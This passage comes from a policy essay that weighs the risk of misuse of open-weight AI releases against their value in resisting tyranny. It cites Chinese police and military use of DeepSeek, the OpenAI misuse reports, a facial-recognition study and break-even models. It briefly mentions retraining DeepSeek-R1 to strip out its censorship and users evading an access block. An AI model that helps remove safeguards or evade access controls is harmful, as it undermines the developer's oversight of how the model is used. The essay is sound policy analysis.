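| Several models, mostly Chinese, run locally | Chinese law enforcement | Internal reports pasted into ChatGPT | Reported deployment |
| ChatGPT (closed) | Propagandists linked to Russia and Iran | Accounts that OpenAI banned | Deployment |

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) drew attention to the military prototype, ChatBIT, and described its military applications as "potential". According to the Taipei Times (2024), six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's leading research body, had adapted one of Meta's early open-weight models to gather and process intelligence. The model had 13 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the Gemma model that now fits on a laptop. Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbid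 military use, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that such terms are hard to enforce.

Chinese defence researchers have since turned to DeepSeek. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. A few months later a team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Both claims come from the makers, and neither shows that the army uses the model in the field.

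The evidence on policing is stronger. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, collects announcements by Chinese officials. In February 2025 Hangzhou said it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a system that combines data from across the city and has helped police find fugitives. The same month, police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. In March the prison administration of Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, and to predict their behaviour.

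The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for this research, but the claims about DeepSeek come from Chinese officials. Those officials may have exaggerated, since Beijing was pressing government bodies to adopt AI. They may also have used DeepSeek through a hosting company instead of running their own copies. Ryan and colleagues think the use of language models in the city systems is still at an early stage.

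OpenAI found other cases by monitoring its own customers. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group, probably in China, that was promoting a tool to search X, Facebook, Telegram and other networks for calls for protests about human rights in China. The group claimed its findings went to Chinese embassies and agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. It asked ChatGPT to correct the tool's code, which referred most often to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. OpenAI could not confirm the claims or find out whether anyone had used the tool.

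The most serious case appeared a year later. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the police called "cyber special operations", which involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. The staff forged documents and impersonated American officials to intimidate critics of the Chinese government. The same person had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later reports suggested that the police had carried out the campaign without its help.

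OpenAI learned of the open-weight models only because the people using them also used ChatGPT. A security service that used only downloaded models would not appear in OpenAI's reports, so the public record probably understates how much security services use open-weight models.

The evidence from Russia and Iran has the same bias, and most of the cases OpenAI found there involve ChatGPT itself. Users linked to Rybar, a Russian network, had it translate and write posts for X and Telegram. Another user, whose account OpenAI banned in 2025, had it write posts and articles for two known Iranian influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that members of another Russian campaign used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models. OpenAI also found that a post's reach depended more on the account's popularity than on whether AI had written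 the post. There seems to be no well-documented public case of police in a poor autocracy running a downloaded language model.

### How facial recognition affected protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of AI's effect on protest, but it covers facial recognition, not language models. Police bought this older technology from companies. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog.

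Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest led police to buy facial-recognition AI. They compared unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually includes a city and the surrounding counties, with police contracts in the next quarter. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases of the technology were about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the economists used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affected whether a prefecture had unrest when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The weather gave the police no other obvious reason to buy AI. Unrest predicted from the weather was followed by an even larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

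It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore examined whether weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI. Leaving out the control variables, their equation is

U = b₁A + b₂W + b₃(A × W),

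where U is unrest, A is the AI that the police had bought by the previous quarter and W is how strongly the weather favoured unrest, all in standard deviations from the average. With their full set of controls, b₂ was 0.95 and b₃ was −0.27. In a prefecture with average AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest therefore raised unrest by 0.95 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by only 0.68, a reduction of a little over a quarter.

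The reduction was larger where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, at about half for a one standard deviation increase in the combined measure. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect. AI that other government departments had bought did not clearly reduce unrest either, which suggests the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

The estimate is imprecise. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent interval for b₃ from about −0.51 to −0.02, so AI might have cut the effect of the weather by more than half or hardly at all. The records of unrest also come from news reports, which the government censors. If police with more AI were better at keeping protests out of the news, the study would overstate how many they prevented. Beraja and colleagues got similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat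 differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The technology may therefore have reduced the number of officers on the street who could refuse an order, as well as the number of protests.

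Language models might have a similar effect, since police could use them to search messages much as they use facial recognition to search video. But nobody appears to have measured this, and the effect could be much larger or smaller. The study is good evidence that AI can help a government suppress protest, but not that open weights can, because the police would have had this technology without them.

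### What a state could get without the release

China can train its own advanced models, so it gains little from anyone else's release. Dario Amodei, who fears a more powerful model that China trains in secret, calls it "irrelevant" whether such models have open weights. The ChatBIT case supports him, because Chinese companies were already publishing their own models when the paper appeared. Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, also saw no way to keep China out because its best AI scientists work so closely with American ones.

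Amodei's argument fits armies and intelligence services better than a county police force. The police in Weiyuan could not have trained a language model, but they announced their DeepSeek platform within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release. They could probably have bought a similar service from a Chinese company, or Beijing could have told DeepSeek to supply one. Publication of the weights saved them time and money but probably did not give them an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

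Other governments cannot train such models but can pay to use them, so open weights mainly give them secrecy and independence. A foreign supplier can monitor a government's requests or end its access, as Anthropic had to cut off its foreign customers in June 2026. A government with its own copy avoids both risks, and outsiders lose the kind of warning that OpenAI's reports gave.

A government that can neither train a model nor buy access to one, such as North Korea's, may gain most from open weights. OpenAI blocks access from the country and has banned accounts that may have belonged to North Koreans who got around the block. A downloaded model needs no account, so there would be none to ban. A release could also give the government the results of years of research that it could not do itself. It would still need chips to run the largest models, so the export controls that Amodei favours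 could limit its use of those models.

Few governments are this isolated, however. Most that American companies refuse to serve can turn to Chinese ones. Ryan and colleagues report that China already exports more AI surveillance technology than any other country. Ryan also warns about exports of China's newer tools in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). If Chinese companies stopped selling to some of these governments but kept publishing weights, open weights would matter much more.

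### Why the police can do more with the same model

The police have more computing power than their opponents, but their main advantage in surveillance is data. If a government intercepted a million short messages a day, each about 100 tokens long, processing them would cost between about $1 and $46 a day at AISI's estimated prices, depending on the open-weight model. The real price might be several times higher, but any police force could afford it. Many opposition groups could too, but they have no intercepted messages to search.

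A model could greatly reduce the number of censors a government needs. If one censor can judge 2,000 messages a day, reading a million a day takes 500 censors. If a model picks out one message in a hundred for a person to check, five are enough. Governments still need some human judgement. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 Chinese job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies still wanted censors who had political acumen and could recognise satire and coded language. Many of these jobs also involved correcting the AI's mistakes, which may help AI to replace the censors.

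The model's mistakes matter less to the police than to people investigating the police. Suppose 100 of the million messages call for a protest, and the model flags 90 of these along with 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent messages, so more than 99 per cent of its warnings would be wrong. An auditor with this record would lose credibility, but a police force that answers to nobody could question everyone on the list, and the resulting fear might itself keep people from protesting.

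The police can also act on what they learn. After the 2022 protests against China's Covid-19 lockdowns, they traced and warned people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Before they had modern language models, they did this by combining cameras with phone trackers and other records. A protester with an excellent model on a laptop could not have obtained the phone records or sent anyone to a police officer's home.

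Chinese courts show why equal access to AI may not lead to equal power. Zuckerberg's courtroom comparison works only if the judge is independent. In China the Communist Party controls the police, prosecutors and courts, and only 418 defendants were acquitted in 2024, according to Ryan and colleagues. The government promotes AI for prosecutors and judges but not for defence lawyers. A defence lawyer could download a model and write a better argument, but the judge would still be under pressure to convict.

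Authoritarian states also have the advantage of a single chain of command. One minister can order every police station to install a model, while members of the opposition have to find and persuade each other, often in secret. But governments do not always coordinate well. Chinese departments have struggled to combine their data, according to Ryan and colleagues, and language models could help them do so.

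Some uses help a government's opponents more than the government. A model that translates well saves some money for a ministry that already employs 50 translators, but it lets an opposition group with no translators reach people it could not reach before. Governments with many clerks, lawyers and programmers should gain least from a model that does such work cheaply. The police benefit more mainly when using the model requires data, official authority or people to enforce its conclusions.

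Open weights can also help citizens get around the censorship built into Chinese models. A Chinese standard requires companies that offer AI to the public to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, some of them political. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove the resulting censorship, which users of a closed service can't do. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

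Open weights help authoritarian states less in languages with few speakers. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because these languages offered little profit. The Chinese government is therefore paying researchers to develop models in these languages, partly to monitor what people write. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of the state-owned phone company China Mobile sought a contractor to move a Tibetan-language model onto Huawei servers. Tibetans who oppose the government have no comparable budget, so a good open-weight Tibetan model might help them more than it would help a government that already had one.

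### Companies that sell to authoritarian governments

Authoritarian governments could still get AI if weights were kept private, because companies sell it to them. iFlyTek, a Chinese company, is a major supplier of language-model systems to China's police, courts and prisons. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which are legally required to remove forbidden posts. Customers of these companies get installation and support as well as the model, so a poorly trained police force may find buying a system more useful than downloading a free model.

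Domestic repression can also help facial-recognition companies sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that these companies produced about ten more software products, or 49 per cent more, in the two years after their first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Such a contract also tripled their chance of starting to export. Laos, a poor one-party state, did not need open weights to get the "Safe City" system that Huawei supplied in 2015, one of the deals in the study's database.

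American companies also work with undemocratic governments. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, with partners including the Emirati company G42. This is not evidence that anyone there uses OpenAI's models for repression. But an autocrat's access to a closed model depends on the owner's business decisions and on the owner's government, and both can change.

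A closed supplier can still refuse the worst requests and report them, as OpenAI did. Refusals are most useful against a government with no good alternative, and fewer governments will lack one as open-weight models improve.

### When release helps the ruler more than the public

A simple model can combine the gains to both sides. Let c be the number of percentage points by which a release raises the public's chance of restraining a ruler, before counting anything the ruler gains. Let s be the number of points by which equally good AI in the ruler's hands lowers that chance, and let a be the probability that the ruler would have had such AI anyway. The net change is

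c − (1 − a) × s.

If a model is four times as useful to the ruler as to the public (c = 1, s = 4), releasing it helps the public only if a is above 75 per cent.

| Ruler | Chance of having equally good AI anyway | Net change in the public's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trains advanced models | 95% | +0.8 points |
| Can buy access | 80% | +0.2 points |
| Can do neither | 10% | −2.6 points |

These numbers are invented, and c would vary by country. In China it may be far below 1, because surveillance makes organising so dangerous. If it were 0.1, the net change there would be −0.1 points instead of +0.8. The table also leaves out the value of secrecy. A ruler who could have bought an equally good model still gains from running one that no supplier can watch or withdraw, and a secrecy gain of more than 0.2 points would make the middle row negative.

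Release is therefore most likely to help the public where the ruler already has good AI, even though the public may be weakest there. Most authoritarian governments can buy AI, so they probably gain only modestly from open weights. But the public's gain is probably modest too, so defenders of release cannot assume that open weights protect people in every dictatorship. In the most isolated ones, open weights may make people less safe.

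## When the asymmetry decides the question: a worked comparison

Whether a release does more good than harm depends on how much it changes the chance of each catastrophe. The number of people needed to cause mass harm or prevent tyranny isn't enough to determine that. If a million people hold the model and each has a one in ten billion chance of causing mass harm, the chance of an attack is only 0.01 per cent, even though one attacker is enough. A small boost to protection that needs many people could reduce the chance of tyranny by far more than 0.01 percentage points, or hardly at all.

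### The break-even point

Let a be the number of percentage points by which a release raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack in a given year. Let t be the number of points by which it lowers the chance of tyranny in the same year, after subtracting whatever it gives tyrants. Let r be how many times worse the tyranny would be than the attack. Counting only these two effects, release does more good than harm when

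t × r > a.

In the earlier example, a release raised the number of capable misusers from 10 to 100, which added 8.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. With a = 8.5, t must exceed 8.5 points if the two catastrophes are equally bad (r = 1), but only 0.85 points if tyranny is ten times worse. All inputs in this comparison are illustrative unless a source is named.

The value of r depends on how many people the tyrant rules, how cruelly and for how long. Someone who compares a pandemic that kills 30 million people with a few years of dictatorship in a small country might put r below 1, while someone who fears a permanent world dictatorship might put it in the thousands. But a high r cannot justify a release that helps rulers more than the public, because t is then negative, and the worse tyranny is, the stronger the case against release.

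The attack risk could also be much smaller than 8.5 points. By Righetti's estimates, capable AI adds about 0.85 points to the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic. Even if one release caused that whole increase, t would need to exceed only 0.085 points at r = 10.

### Resistance near the threshold and far from it

Suppose that at least 35 of 1,000 people must act to stop a tyrant, and that each acts independently with probability p. The chance that enough of them act is the sum, over every number j from 35 to 1,000, of

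C(1000, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ,

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from 1,000. If p rises from 3 to 4 per cent, the chance of success rises from about 20 to about 81 per cent. The protection is collective, yet a change of one percentage point in each person's behaviour transforms the outcome.

If p, each person's chance of acting, rises from 1 to 2 per cent instead, the chance of success goes from practically zero to 0.13 per cent, because the crowd is still far too small.

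These are chances of success once people need to resist. The value of t is the gain multiplied by the chance that a would-be tyrant gets that far. The table uses 10 per cent for that chance and 8.5 points for a. It leaves out anything the tyrant gains from the release.

| Each person's chance of acting | Chance that enough people act | t | Release does more good if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% → 4% | 20% → 81% | 6.1 points | 1.4 |
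| 3% → 3.03% | 20.0% → 21.6% | 0.16 points | about 50 |
| 1% → 2% | almost 0% → 0.13% | 0.013 points | about 640 |
| 2% → 2.02% | 0.13% → 0.16% | 0.002 points | about 3,600 |

The second and fourth rows are probably more realistic than the others, because a private model reduces the work of resisting much more than it reduces the danger. In both rows the model makes each person 1 per cent more likely to act. The benefit is about 70 times as large in the second row as in the fourth only because the crowd in the second row was already close to the threshold.

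A threshold also magnifies losses. If the police use the same model to frighten people and p falls from 3 to 2.5 per cent, the chance of success drops from 20 to about 3 per cent. A release could therefore do serious damage in a country where the opposition is close to winning.

The assumption of independence makes all these changes too sharp. In a country of 50 million with the same 3.5 per cent threshold, the formula implies that success goes from almost impossible to almost certain as p rises from 3.49 to 3.51 per cent. Real people react to the same events and to each other, so nobody could know p that precisely in advance. If p is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 per cent, raising it by one point increases the chance of success by about 21 points on average instead of 61. That is still a large gain, and most of it comes from the 3 per cent case, where the movement was just short of the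 threshold.

### Who would get the model's abilities anyway

Both a and t depend on what people could do without the release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for attackers and for defenders such as software maintainers. Each group without the model looks for a substitute, perhaps by stealing weights or waiting for a foreign release, and finds one at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after T years is e^(−λT), so release adds that fraction of the model's usefulness to what the group would otherwise have had.

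At Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43 years. At the end of the first year, release has added 39 per cent of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders. If attackers instead take five years on average to find one and defenders eight months, the figures are 82 and 22 per cent, and withholding the model mainly delays the attackers. Amateur attackers have hardly any substitutes, so release gives them almost all of that usefulness.

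Commey does not model tyranny, but the same reasoning applies to it. A government that trains its own models loses little when a developer withholds one. Dissidents, like amateur attackers, have few other ways to get a comparable model that nobody can withdraw. Withholding therefore most restricts both the amateur attackers whom opponents of release most want to stop and the dissidents whom its defenders most want to help.

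Commey also compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with removable safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent, the head start in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the range of inputs tested, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access, for example, came out best in 8 per cent of combinations when Commey tried a narrow range and in 32 per cent with a wide range.

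One input was a lasting loss from controlled access, for example if somebody captures the system for political ends. Controlled access won 26 per cent of the time in the quarter of combinations where this loss was smallest, and 13 per cent in the quarter where it was largest. Setting the loss at zero, as Commey does in the main example, leaves out much of what defenders of open weights fear.

### Conditions that favour each side

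The asymmetry argument is most convincing under four conditions:

1. The release gives many capable misusers help that they could not have got elsewhere.
2. Nobody can produce and distribute a defence before an attack kills large numbers of people.
3. Participation in resistance is far from the threshold, and no single defender can protect everybody.
4. Several independent actors who can stop one another control the best closed models.

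The fourth condition matters because a release cannot reduce a risk by more than the risk itself. When five people controlled a powerful AI system and three had to agree for a takeover to succeed, the chance of one was 0.12 per cent. If those five were the only possible tyrants, t could be no more than 0.12 points, and r would have to exceed about 70 to justify the release. With a sole controller and a 5 per cent chance of a takeover, t could be as high as 5 points, and an r of 1.7 might be enough.

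The argument does not need all four conditions. If a is more than tiny and nobody can protect the public alone, participation far below the threshold can decide the question against release. A strong defence against misuse can also decide it in favour of release. If screening DNA orders stopped 90 per cent of the attacks in the earlier example, a would fall from 8.5 to 0.9 points, and at r = 10 the release would need to cut the risk of tyranny by only 0.09 points.

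The argument also fails if one successful defender is enough. In the earlier example of teams searching for hidden loyalties, going from ten teams to a hundred raised the chance of stopping a ruler's AI system by about 12 points. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such a system exists and would otherwise lead to tyranny, t is 1.2 points, and release is worthwhile if r exceeds about seven. This assumes that the teams can examine the ruler's system, which releasing a different model does not guarantee.

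Finally, the argument is weak if a single person or government can direct all the closed models. Greenblatt makes a similar point about his own, different fear in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, where he writes that accepting the deaths from open weights probably would not make sense if he expected the world to handle later AI risks reasonably. The worse people expect closed developers and governments to behave, the more reason they have to accept some risk of misuse.

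### Irreversible losses on both sides

Opponents of release often urge special caution because nobody can recall published weights. But withholding them could also allow permanent harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every option in a decision may carry irreversible losses. For example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions avoids lasting damage to the climate but could increase reliance on nuclear energy, which carries its own irreversible risks.

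A regime that has replaced its soldiers, police and officials with obedient machines might be very hard to remove. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any year, so it lasts 20 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, the average would rise to 200 years. If every year were equally bad, r would be ten times as high, and a tenth of the original t would be enough to justify release. Nobody knows whether AI would have so large an effect. Many dictatorships have ended because their rulers split or lost a war, and machines would not necessarily prevent either.

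The danger from published weights can last as long as a tyranny, though better defences could reduce it over time. If the extra risk fell by a fifth every year, the yearly increases would add up, over all time, to five times the first year's. If it never fell, the total would keep growing. A fair comparison therefore adds up both risks over the same long period, rather than weighing one year of possible attacks against centuries of tyranny.

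### The value of waiting

There is often a reason to delay an irreversible choice when more information is on the way. Sunstein traces this idea to a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest. Loggers can still cut down a preserved forest later, but nobody can restore it once they have. Economists call the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible action "quasi-option value", a term the OECD uses in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

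Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example with two periods. An irreversible project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Going ahead at once is worth 1 on average:

½ × 4 − 1 = 1.

By the second period, the decision-maker knows which payoff is coming. Someone who waited will go ahead only if it is 4, for a net gain of 3. Waiting is therefore worth

β × ½ × 3 = 1.5β,

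where β is the value today of one unit in the second period. Waiting is better if β is above two thirds.

For open weights, the project is a release that will either do 3 units of good by protecting people from tyranny or do 1 unit of harm through misuse. β can stand for the chance that the protection is still worth having after the delay. If there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody seizes power in the meantime and makes a later release useless, waiting is worth 1.2, which is more than immediate release. If the chance is 40 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.9, which is less than immediate release, because a developer that waits for certainty loses more in protection than it gains from the information.

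The result changes if the possible harm is much larger. If misuse would do 10 units of harm, immediate release is worth −3.5 on average, and waiting is better no matter how likely a seizure of power is. Supporters of release would have to show that the harm is smaller or less likely, because the urgency of the threat from tyranny would not be enough to justify release.

Waiting is also worth less if the developer learns little from it. Suppose that in the original example a safety test gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time. A developer that waits and then follows the test gains 1.1 on average, before counting the protection lost during the delay. If the delay forfeits 10 per cent of it, the value falls to 0.99, slightly less than the value of releasing immediately. Real tests may be no better, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that unpredictable advances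 in ability make it hard to evaluate open-weight models before release.

A delay meant to give defenders a head start succeeds only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute. Commey calculates that if defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year delay succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

### Which catastrophe to be cautious about

People who cannot estimate a, t or r may prefer a rule of caution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the basic idea is to take measures against a serious threat even when harm is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues apply something like this to misuse when they conclude that a model must not be released at all if it cannot be released safely. Someone who applied the same rule to tyranny could conclude that nobody may keep a powerful model private unless it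 is certain that no one will use it to seize power. These conclusions contradict each other, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Clarke (2005), in *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle*, makes this objection about new technologies in general, including AI. He argues that versions of the principle strong enough to justify significant restrictions lead to contradictory recommendations, while weaker versions do not support the restrictions. Sunstein likewise believes that a strong version would forbid both regulating and not regulating. Defenders of the principle reply, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it applies only to severe dangers and that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually unequal. Limiting the principle to severe dangers does not help here, because a pandemic and a lasting tyranny are both severe. The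 two dangers may be unequal, but people still have to compare a with t × r to find out which is greater.

The maximin rule is a more exact version of caution. It selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. But a mass-casualty attack and a tyranny could both happen whether or not a particular developer publishes its weights, so the worst outcome is roughly the same either way and the rule doesn't favor either option. It would favor one only under an implausible assumption, either that withholding the weights makes an attack impossible or that releasing them makes tyranny impossible.

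The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only under certain conditions, including that the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes and that people care little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees. Buying insurance fits these conditions, because the worst that can happen to the buyer is a wasted premium. Neither choice about open weights offers an acceptable minimum.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) examines a rule that does take likelihoods into account. It favours the option less likely to end in disaster, provided that the disasters are equally bad, their likelihoods are not negligible and the difference between those likelihoods is large enough. The rule therefore applies to open weights only when the two catastrophes are equally bad (r = 1), so it cannot help people who disagree about which is worse. When it does apply, it compares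 t with a, much as the break-even inequality does.

Stefánsson also proves that ignoring small differences in catastrophic risk can lead to inconsistent choices, given some other plausible assumptions. In the earlier example, a regulator who ignored increases below one percentage point would allow all nine successive releases, which together raise the risk by 8.5 points, but would reject a single release that raised it by the same amount.
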